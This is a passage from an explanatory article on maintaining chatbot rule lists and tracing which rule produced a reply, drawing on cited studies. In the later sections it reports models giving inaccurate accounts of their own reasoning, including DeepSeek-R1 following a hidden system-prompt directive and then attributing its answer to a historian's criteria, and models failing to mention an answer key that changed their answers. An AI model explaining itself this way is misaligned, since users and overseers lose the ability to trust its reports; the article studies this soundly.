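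Cai and colleagues provide some evidence that changing a rule improves compliance. They looked at code written before and after changes to 160 rules, and average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Some of these rules were new, so the 49% partly reflects code written before the rule existed. Developers may also have fixed the code by hand at the same time. Compliance peaked at 76% in the update that changed the rule and dropped to about 65% four or five updates later.

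The gains varied a lot by subject. Compliance with rules about which software packages to use rose from 33% to 98%, while compliance with documentation rules rose only from 34% to 40%. Cai and colleagues advise developers to replace general instructions with specific ones with a clear trigger, such as to update a particular document whenever files in a particular folder change.

### Merging duplicates step by step

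Merging can be done in four steps:

1. Turn each rule into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
2. Sort the rules into clusters whose numbers are close together.
3. Write one rule for each cluster of duplicates.
4. Test the new rule on the messages that the original rules were meant for.

Searching for repeated words can miss duplicates that are worded differently. When Shanto and colleagues compared AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files from the same project, the typical pair shared 93% of its topics but only 27% of its headings. One file might have a section called "Running tests" and the other a section called "Test commands".

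But rules on the same topic often aren't duplicates. Only a third of the matched sections gave the same guidance, and half gave different guidance that was worth keeping. Rules 1 and 2 would probably end up in the same cluster because both concern the number of recommendations. The user should therefore read the rules in a cluster together and decide whether they repeat, complement or contradict each other before she merges any.

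*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses clustering for a different purpose. It starts with pairs of texts and a record of which text someone preferred in each pair, and tries to find a short list of principles that explains the choices. A language model proposes principles for each pair, such as "select the more polite output". Because it handles the pairs separately, it produces many near-duplicates. The k-means algorithm then groups the principles into *k* clusters, a number the researchers choose, and the method keeps one principle from each cluster at random.

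Findeis and colleagues then test the principles. For each pair of texts, a model decides whether a principle favours the first text, favours the second or isn't relevant. The researchers keep the principles that help predict the recorded choices, and drop any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

In one experiment, researchers reversed people's recorded preferences, so that the right answers went against the model's own inclinations. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without principles and 66% with them. A short list can carry a lot of information about what someone wants, but the model still got about a third of the choices wrong. It also only had to pick the better of two texts, which is easier than writing a reply that follows every rule.

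This method was designed to derive principles from preferences, not to tidy a user's list, and two of its steps would be risky for that purpose. Picking one principle at random from a cluster loses information if the cluster contains more than duplicates, and the 10% cutoff would delete a rule about a nut allergy if food rarely came up. Findeis and colleagues also warn that using too few clusters may drop good principles before they are tested. Using too many only leaves some duplicates, which is the safer mistake for a user's list too.

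In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 58 principles for training a model and reduced them to 15. They used Exploratory Graph Analysis, a method from psychological testing that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways, and a related method that finds redundant items. A model trained on the 15 principles did well on safety tests and kept its ability in reasoning and mathematics.

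So almost three quarters of the principles could be removed without hurting those scores. But a score averaged over many questions can't show whether a particular principle still has an effect, and a user may care a lot about a rule that rarely applies. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Kyrychenko and colleagues were trying to clean up rules that a user had written for herself.

Someone with 40 rules can ask her chatbot to group those that require the same behaviour, then read each group herself. She doesn't need an embedding model. The fourth step matters more than how she groups the rules, and she can use the saved messages from her conflict checks as the tests.

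### How a merge can lose a condition

VacationBot's rules 3 and 4 look like good candidates for merging:

- Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options.
- When the user mentions a location, ask about their interests before giving an itinerary.

Merging rules 3 and 4 into "Ask about budget and interests before making suggestions" cuts them from 23 words to 8 but drops their conditions. Rule 3 applied only to vacation options, and rule 4 only to itineraries for a place the user had mentioned. Under the merged rule, the chatbot would have to ask someone already in Lisbon about her budget and interests before suggesting a restaurant for tonight.

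A version that keeps the conditions would be "Before giving vacation options, ask my budget. Before giving an itinerary for a place I mention, ask what interests me." This saves only three words, so there is little reason to merge the rules. Adding "If both apply, ask both questions in one message" would be more useful, because VacationBot had stopped asking about anything except budget.

A rule can also lose its scope when someone moves it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a file that says "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". Without those headings, the instruction seems to apply to the whole project. Sharma's tool therefore records the headings above each instruction and has a language model write them into the rule, which here becomes "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests."

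That restores the scope but also adds a reference to all unit and integration tests, which neither the instruction nor its headings mentioned. A user who asks a model to merge her rules should therefore look for additions as well as losses. She can check that the new rule keeps the conditions, requirements and exceptions of each original rule and adds nothing else.

### Is it ever useful to repeat a rule?

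Repeating rules can improve compliance. In one of the conversation tests described earlier, repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised compliance by 22 percentage points, though a similar reminder raised it much less when the rules were already in one place. Both tests deliberately repeated the whole set, so they don't show whether it helps to have two versions of the same rule at different points in a list.

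Such accidental duplicates are harder to maintain. If a user changes the limit in "Keep replies under 20 words" to 50 and forgets that another rule says "Never write more than 20 words", the two rules will set different limits and cause confusion. Several of the 13 overlaps that Mason found in Claude Code's prompt carry the same risk.

Removing duplicates may not improve adherence much, however. A reply that satisfies one of two duplicates also satisfies the other, so a list of ten rules with one duplicate contains only nine separate requirements. The main benefit is that the user has fewer places to look when she wants to change a rule.

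If a user suspects that a rule works only because it appears twice, she can delete one copy and compare the replies. If compliance drops, she can put the copy back as an exact repeat at the end of the list, where she will remember to update it.

### Loading rules only when they apply

Coding agents can keep specialised instructions in separate files, called skills, and read them only when a task requires them, so that the rest of the time these instructions don't distract the model from other rules. Dos Santos and colleagues confirmed that 29 of their 100 files contained instructions that belonged in a skill. For example, the file for quickemu, a program for running virtual machines, explained how to add support for a new operating system, which few tasks involve.

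They recommend moving such instructions out of the main file, but they didn't measure whether this improved adherence. It would save space, but it also creates a new way to fail, because the model can't follow a rule that the system forgot to load. Loading a rule selectively improves compliance only if

*r* × *p*ₛ > *p*ₗ

where *r* is the share of relevant replies for which the system loads the rule, *p*ₛ is how often the chatbot follows the rule in a short list, and *p*ₗ is how often it follows it in the full list. If the short list raises compliance from 85% to 95%, the system has to load the rule at least 90% of the time when it applies. If compliance in the full list is already 93%, it can miss only about one time in fifty.

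How often the system misses a rule depends partly on how well the rule's condition is described. Dos Santos and colleagues found 14 files that refer to other documents without explaining what those documents are for. According to one guide they quote, Claude often ignores a file when the instructions mention only its location. Some conditions are also hard to check in advance. VacationBot's rule 3 applies when the bot is about to suggest a holiday, so the system would have to predict whether the model's reply will suggest one.

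A user can do a simple version of this by hand. If her chatbot supports projects, she can keep her holiday rules in one project and her work rules in another, and leave only the rules that always apply in her account-wide instructions. The product then doesn't have to predict which rules apply, but she has to start each chat in the right place.

### Letting a program enforce the rule

Users don't need to rely on the model to follow rules that a program can check. Dos Santos and colleagues found that 58 of their 100 files contained style rules that ordinary formatting tools can enforce, such as limits on line length.

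Sharma's ContextCov automatically turns written instructions into checks. Some checks block a forbidden command before the agent runs it, while others search the code for banned patterns or look for files in the wrong folder. When the agent breaks a rule, it receives a message that names the rule and usually suggests a correction. A few rules, such as a ban on using settings that belong to another component, depend on the purpose of the code. A judge model checks these and only issues warnings, because it may be wrong.

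Sharma tested the system on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. Agents followed 88.3% of the rules with this feedback, compared with 67.0% with only the instructions in their prompt. When a language model reviewed the work instead, they followed 50.3%, and the feedback cost 3.4 times as much. The agents still solved the tasks about as well as before.

The 21-percentage-point gain over written instructions alone depends on whether each check matches what the rule's author meant. An agent that keeps revising until it passes a check will score well on it even if the check is slightly wrong.

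Few chatbot rules are as easy to check as these programming rules. A program could enforce VacationBot's 20-word limit by sending longer drafts back for revision, but it couldn't enforce rule 5 (consider what the user said earlier). People using an ordinary chatbot usually can't run a program on a reply before they see it, so this method mostly suits people who build their own chatbots.

If a program reliably enforces a rule, users can remove the rule from the prompt. The model will then break it more often in first drafts, however, and each revision takes time. Keeping a short version of the rule in the prompt and using the program as a backup may be faster.

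### Length controls and fine-tuning

One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues found it odd to control the length of replies with a sentence. The participant imagined using a slider to set the length, and giving an example of the desired layout instead of describing it. Petridis and colleagues didn't build or test either idea.

If a product replaces a rule with a slider but turns the setting into a hidden sentence in the prompt, the user's list gets shorter while the model still has as many instructions as before. The product's developers can at least test that sentence carefully. A single setting also can't express a condition, so a user who wants short answers but long lists would still need a rule.

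Petridis and colleagues also suggest, as future work, using the principles to create examples for fine-tuning, which means training the model further so that it follows the rules without needing them in the prompt. Results from Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't work equally well for every rule. Their trained models did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with those about what to do. When choosing principles, however, the researchers had found that positive wording matched people's preferences better.

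Fine-tuning also makes mistakes harder to undo, because removing a trained habit takes more training. The user would have to resolve any conflicts before training. If someone trained VacationBot on examples of rules 1 and 2 as they stand, some examples would teach it to answer a request for a recommendation with ten hotels, and others with one.

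## Finding out which rule produced a reply

In the workshop that preceded ConstitutionMaker, participants wanted to test single principles on particular parts of a conversation. The early version of the tool let them restart the conversation, but not switch a principle on or off. Petridis and colleagues made easier testing one of their three design goals, and the finished tool lets users rewind the conversation. A user can run a small test of a new rule by adding it, rewinding and reading three new replies. But rewinding always uses the whole current list, so it doesn't show which of, say, twelve older rules produced an odd reply.

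### Three questions about the same rule

A label such as "Rule 2 used" next to a reply could mean that the rule applied to the message, that the reply followed it, or that the reply would have been different without the rule. Three invented replies from VacationBot show how these three meanings can differ.

| Rule | What happens | Applied? | Followed? | Changed the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten recommendations | The bot lists five hotels, but would have listed three without the rule | Yes | No | Yes |
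| One recommendation if I ask for one | The user asks to see all the options and gets one hotel | No | Not relevant | Yes |
| At most 20 words | The bot answers a yes-or-no question in six words, as it would have anyway | Yes | Yes | No |

The last case is probably common, because many of the principles that people wrote with ConstitutionMaker described something the bot was already doing.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for documents that a model reads before it answers. It calls a source corroborative if the source supports a statement, and contributive if the source caused the model to write the statement. When a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the sentence caused the claim even though nothing in the document supports it. Similarly, a badly worded rule can cause a reply that breaks it.

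Four methods are available for tracing a reply to a rule, and they answer different questions.

| Method | What it can establish | Work for a list of 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot to cite its rules | Which rules might be worth testing | One extra line in the reply |
| Checking the reply against each rule | Which rules applied and which the reply followed | 12 checks |
| Ablation | How much a rule changes the chance of a behaviour | 260 replies, at 20 per condition |
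| Salience scores | Which parts of the prompt the chosen words are most sensitive to | One calculation, with access to the model's internals |

### Asking the chatbot

A user can tell her chatbot to end each reply with a list of the rules it used. The list is useful only if it includes every rule that changed the reply and no others.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this ability with trivia questions and common misconceptions. They added a suggested answer to each question and asked the model to finish with a line naming any information it had relied on. Then they asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion but at most once without it. They counted the suggestion as making no difference if the model gave that answer at least three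 times without it, or had not given that answer even with the suggestion.

Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions it named and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out. A model would score 0.50 by always naming the suggestion, never naming it, or guessing at random. The eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

| Model | Named a suggestion that changed its answer | Named a suggestion that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
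|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Making the question more precise didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told two smaller open models to name only information that would have changed the answer, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.51 and Qwen3-14B got worse, from 0.80 to 0.72.

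A user's rules usually go in the system prompt, and eight of the frontier models were also tested with a note there that gave the answer. When the note was labeled as an answer key for grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it in 92% of the 40 cases where it changed the model's answer and never when it didn't. When the note was worded neutrally, Gemini mentioned it every time it changed the answer, but also 96% of the time when it didn't. GPT-5 never mentioned the answer key in the eight cases where it changed the model's answer. The exact rates are uncertain with so few cases, but a user can't assume that a model that accurately cites one kind of instruction will accurately cite another.

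Training can help. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, after correcting the last line of each to match the results of the removal test. The model's score on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86, but its score on notes in the system prompt rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. The training examples didn't include such notes, so the method might still work for them.

All these tests concern facts with short answers. A rule about tone affects every sentence, and its influence may be easier or harder for a model to recognise.

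Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, come closer to testing whether a model can identify which rule was responsible. They divided prompts into three components, removed each in turn to see which removal changed the answer most often, and asked the model to pick that component. Six frontier models were right 81% of the time on average. This looks much better than the results for suggestions, but the model only had to choose from three options, and always choosing the most common correct option might also score well. Across nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, the best of 18 models beat simple strategies like this by an average of only 0.147, where a perfect score is 1.

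One of the mistakes would be easy for a user to believe. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle at a combined six pieces a minute, and told to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It answered "1" in all five attempts, which is correct, so it had ignored the instruction to give a smaller number. Removing that instruction changed none of the answers, while removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five, mostly to 60. But when the researchers asked Opus 4.7 which part of the prompt mattered most, it chose the instruction to give a smaller number.

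A correct explanation doesn't prove that the model can observe its own workings. After fine-tuning on a task about how edits would affect answers, a Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves in another pairing, so the evidence is mixed. A model may often explain its reply by rereading the prompt and making a plausible guess, which another model could do just as well.

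Sometimes a model leaves an instruction it noticed out of its explanation. In one example in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a hidden directive in the system prompt led DeepSeek-R1 to omit Abraham Lincoln from an answer. In its private reasoning, the model mentioned the directive and noted that Lincoln would traditionally be in the top five, but when it explained the answer, it claimed to have applied a historian's criteria. This is a single case with a deliberately hostile instruction, so it doesn't show how often models give false explanations when they follow ordinary rules.

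### Checking the reply against the list

A person, a program or a judge model can check whether each rule applied to the message and whether the reply followed it. The results are only as reliable as the checker, and judge models make mistakes.

Checking which rules a reply follows can't show what caused it. If VacationBot recommends one hotel in 15 words, the reply follows both the rule about one recommendation and the 20-word limit. Either rule could be why it stopped at one hotel, or it might have done so without any rules. The check still narrows the possible causes, because rules about visas or prices are unlikely to explain why it recommended only one.

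Automatic checks can also help find where a system went wrong. *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) describes a system that chooses written strategies from a collection, combines them into a prompt and then answers a question. The researchers took 150 correct answers and introduced one fault into the process behind each. They made the system choose an irrelevant strategy, left a chosen strategy out of the prompt, or replaced one with harmful advice. An automatic check then identified the faulty part with an average F1 of 0.84.

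A chatbot that loads rules only when they seem relevant can have similar faults, since it may load the wrong rule, omit the right one or load a rule that is itself bad. But these tests each had exactly one fault and a known correct answer. The check also involved choosing between only three parts of the system, which is easier than choosing between dozens of rules.

### Removing a rule and asking again

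Ablation measures what a rule changes. The user chooses a behaviour that she can recognise in a reply, such as recommending only one hotel, and compares how often it occurs with and without the rule:

effect of rule *i* = P(behaviour with all rules) − P(behaviour without rule *i*)

If VacationBot recommends one hotel in 90% of replies with the full list of rules and in 30% when rule 2 is removed, the effect of rule 2 is 0.60. A negative effect means the rule makes the behaviour less common. This method can also reveal side effects, because the behaviour can be something the rule doesn't ask for.

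Everything else has to stay the same, including the earlier turns of the conversation. The comparison measures how likely a behaviour is, so it can't prove what caused one particular reply. If VacationBot leaves out the price once in a hundred replies whichever rules are present, the omission may not come from any rule.

Testing a list of 12 rules takes 13 conditions, one with the full list and one without each rule. With 20 replies per condition, that makes 260 replies. When both shares are near one half, the standard error of the difference is

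√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.16

The margin of error is therefore about 0.31 either way, and an effect of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 200 replies per condition, or 2,600 in total. Testing many rules also produces false alarms. Even if none of the 12 rules had any effect, an average of 0.6 rules per test would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold.

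The user can make the comparisons more precise with the same 260 replies by giving more of them to the full list, which is part of every comparison. With 56 replies for the full list and 17 for each shorter one, the standard error falls from 0.16 to 0.14. Reducing the number of suspected rules helps more. With four suspected rules, the user can collect 50 replies per condition, or 250 in total, and the standard error is 0.10.

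### When two rules do the same job

Removing a rule may have no measured effect even when that rule is enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose two duplicate rules tell VacationBot to ask about the user's budget. It asks in 95% of replies with either or both rules, and in 30% with neither. Removing either rule alone leaves the rate at 95%, so each has a measured effect of zero. Someone who trusted both results and deleted both rules would reduce the rate to 30%.

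Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by adding the rules one at a time and averaging how much each rule changes the behaviour over every possible order. Whichever duplicate is added first raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.95, a gain of 0.65, and the other then adds nothing. On average, each duplicate gets a credit of 0.325, and the two credits add up to the full gain.

They can hide a different problem, though. The second row of this table shows two rules that work only as a pair, for example because one defines a term that the other uses.

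| Invented pair | Neither rule | Either rule alone | Both rules | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.325 |
| Rules that work only together | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.325 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, but deleting one rule is harmless in the first and removes the whole benefit in the second. Someone deciding what to delete therefore needs to know what happens when rules are removed. If she suspects two rules overlap, she should remove each alone and then both together. Merging duplicates before testing avoids some of these cases.

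Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of rules. A list of *n* rules has 2ⁿ combinations, so 12 rules have 4,096, which requires 81,920 replies at 20 per combination. Each additional rule doubles the number, and 40 rules have about a trillion combinations. In practice, researchers have to test a random sample of combinations.

ContextCite keeps or removes each part of a text at random and scores how likely the model would be to produce its original reply from what remains. After testing several combinations, it fits a simple formula in which each part raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, rather than calculating Shapley values. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 random combinations to analyse 98 sentences. That worked because two sentences were mainly responsible for the reply, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum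 of their separate effects.

Random removal helps with duplicates because both copies are missing from about a quarter of the shortened prompts. But the method may need more removals for rules than for documents, because a factual claim often depends on one or two sentences, while the wording of a recommendation may depend on separate rules about length, tone, diet and price. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, not on rule lists.

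It also uses the model's probability for the exact reply, which saves generating new replies for every combination. Chatbots don't normally show these probabilities to users. Developers can reduce the computation further by using a smaller model, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that the resulting scores match the original model's less well. For the same reason, testing a rule on a smaller chatbot may give the wrong answer about the one a user talks to.

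### Highlighting the responsible text

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes Sequence Salience, a Google tool that scores the text leading up to a chosen part of a reply without removing any of it. The user selects that part, and the tool calculates how much the model's probability for those words would shift if the numbers representing each earlier word changed slightly. It adds up the scores for each sentence or paragraph and shades the highest-scoring ones darker.

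In one demonstration, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes from a menu. The user can't eat eggs, but the model recommends quiche Lorraine. The colours point to a worked example in the prompt that recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. The developer corrects the example and adds two principles, the first requiring a brief analysis and the second a clear statement about dietary restrictions. The model now calls the dish unsuitable. The second principle strongly influences that recommendation, about as much as the analysis the model wrote just before it.

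That last result shows why the scores need careful interpretation. The principle probably affected the analysis too, and the analysis then affected the recommendation. A score for the recommendation alone leaves out this indirect effect. ContextCite has the same limitation when it traces one sentence of a reply, because it keeps the earlier sentences fixed.

Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most methods of this kind don't causally predict what a model will do. A high score gives the user a reason to try removing a rule, but she can't predict the result from the score. Long segments may also look more important because the tool adds up scores over more words, although the researchers didn't find this a major problem in their examples. The tool needs access to the model's internals and works with open models such as Gemma and Llama 2, so people using an ordinary chatbot can't apply it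 to their own conversations.

### Removing blocks from Claude Code's prompt

Removing one instruction can change whether a model follows the others. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, measured this with the same 56 blocks of Claude Code's system prompt that he had analysed for contradictions. He kept 34 blocks in place because removing them would have broken the agent's tools or its security policy. For each of the other 22, he wrote a test message and a way to score, from 0 to 1, whether the model followed the instruction.

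With the prompt in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.85 over the 22 tests. Removing any one of the 22 blocks lowered the average. The largest drop, 0.14, came from removing the block against giving time estimates. A block's own test can lower the average by at most 1/22, or 0.045, so most of that drop must have come from worse adherence to other instructions. If the prompt were overloaded, removing a rule should instead have improved adherence to the rest.

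With the full prompt translated into Spanish, however, Haiku averaged 0.74, and removing a block usually raised the average. Removing the block about time estimates, for example, raised it by 0.08. Mason also removed blocks in pairs, which lowered the average by 0.116 in English and raised it by 0.010 in Spanish. He concludes that the instructions cooperate in English and compete in Spanish.

Mason attributes the difference to the force of commands in each language. To test this, he rewrote three Spanish instructions as descriptions. For example, an instruction to use certain tools very frequently became a statement that their frequency of use was very high. In the new version, removing pairs lowered the average by 0.055, and removing some instructions he hadn't rewritten also led to larger losses. He compared only the original and the rewritten prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate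 the effect of dropping commands from that of other wording changes.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. Mason compares every removal with the same score for the full prompt, so an error in that score would shift all the effects in one direction. If the English score was slightly too high and the Spanish one too low, removals would appear to hurt in English and help in Spanish. The blocks' effects in the two languages had a correlation of −0.27, which could easily arise by chance with 22 blocks. The average gain of 0.010 from removing pairs in Spanish is close to zero.

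Mason lists further limits. He ran each test only three times and studied a single prompt. The experiments with pairs used only Haiku, and no native speakers checked the translations. In some tests the model judged its own replies, though the paper puts the number of these tests at 7 in one place and 18 in another. The study cost $69, so repeating it with more replies and an independent judge would be affordable.

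The English result is still a useful warning for someone testing her own list. If she removes a rule to see whether it caused an odd reply, she should also check whether the chatbot still follows the rules she cares about most.

### Tracing one odd reply

Suppose a user has told VacationBot that she is travelling with a dog. She asks to see hotels near the beach and gets only one. She saves the conversation up to that point, checks the reply against her list of rules, and finds that it breaks rule 1 (at least ten recommendations). Rule 2 (one recommendation) is an obvious possible cause. Rule 6 (at most 20 words) is another, because one hotel with a short description could take up the whole limit.

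She could ask the chatbot to suggest other rules that might have produced the reply, but she would still have to test them. She continues the saved conversation 20 times under each of four conditions. The results are invented.

| Rules in the prompt | Replies with only one hotel, of 20 |
|---|---|
| All rules | 18 |
| Without rule 2 | 17 |
| Without rule 6 | 16 |
| Without rules 2 and 6 | 2 |

Removing either rule alone makes no clear difference. Removing both reduces the share of replies that recommend only one hotel from 90% to 10%, so either rule is enough to keep the reply to one hotel. One rule is about the number of recommendations and the other is about the number of words, but for this question they have the same effect.

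The test takes 80 replies, far fewer than removing each rule in turn would take, and gives a clearer answer. The user now knows that she has to limit rule 2 to requests for a choice and exempt lists from rule 6. If she had tested only rule 2, she would probably have concluded that it had nothing to do with the missing hotels.

### Does this help people repair their lists?

None of these studies tested whether people fix their lists better when they can see which rule produced a reply. Both versions of ConstitutionMaker had the rewind feature, so comparing them doesn't show whether it helped. Tenney and colleagues demonstrated Sequence Salience with their own examples and didn't run a user study. Zhou and colleagues left for future work the question of whether people act on a model's citations.

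Two studies offer some indirect evidence. Zeng and colleagues tried using models' reports about themselves to improve prompts. The reports yielded useful ideas to test, but the benefits were small and depended on the setting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to keep only the most relevant parts of a document and had the model answer again, which improved question answering on several benchmarks. However, those changes were made by software, not by people editing their own rules.

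Blaming the wrong rule could also make repairs worse. In the puzzle example, a user who believed Opus 4.7's explanation would have deleted an instruction the model was already ignoring.
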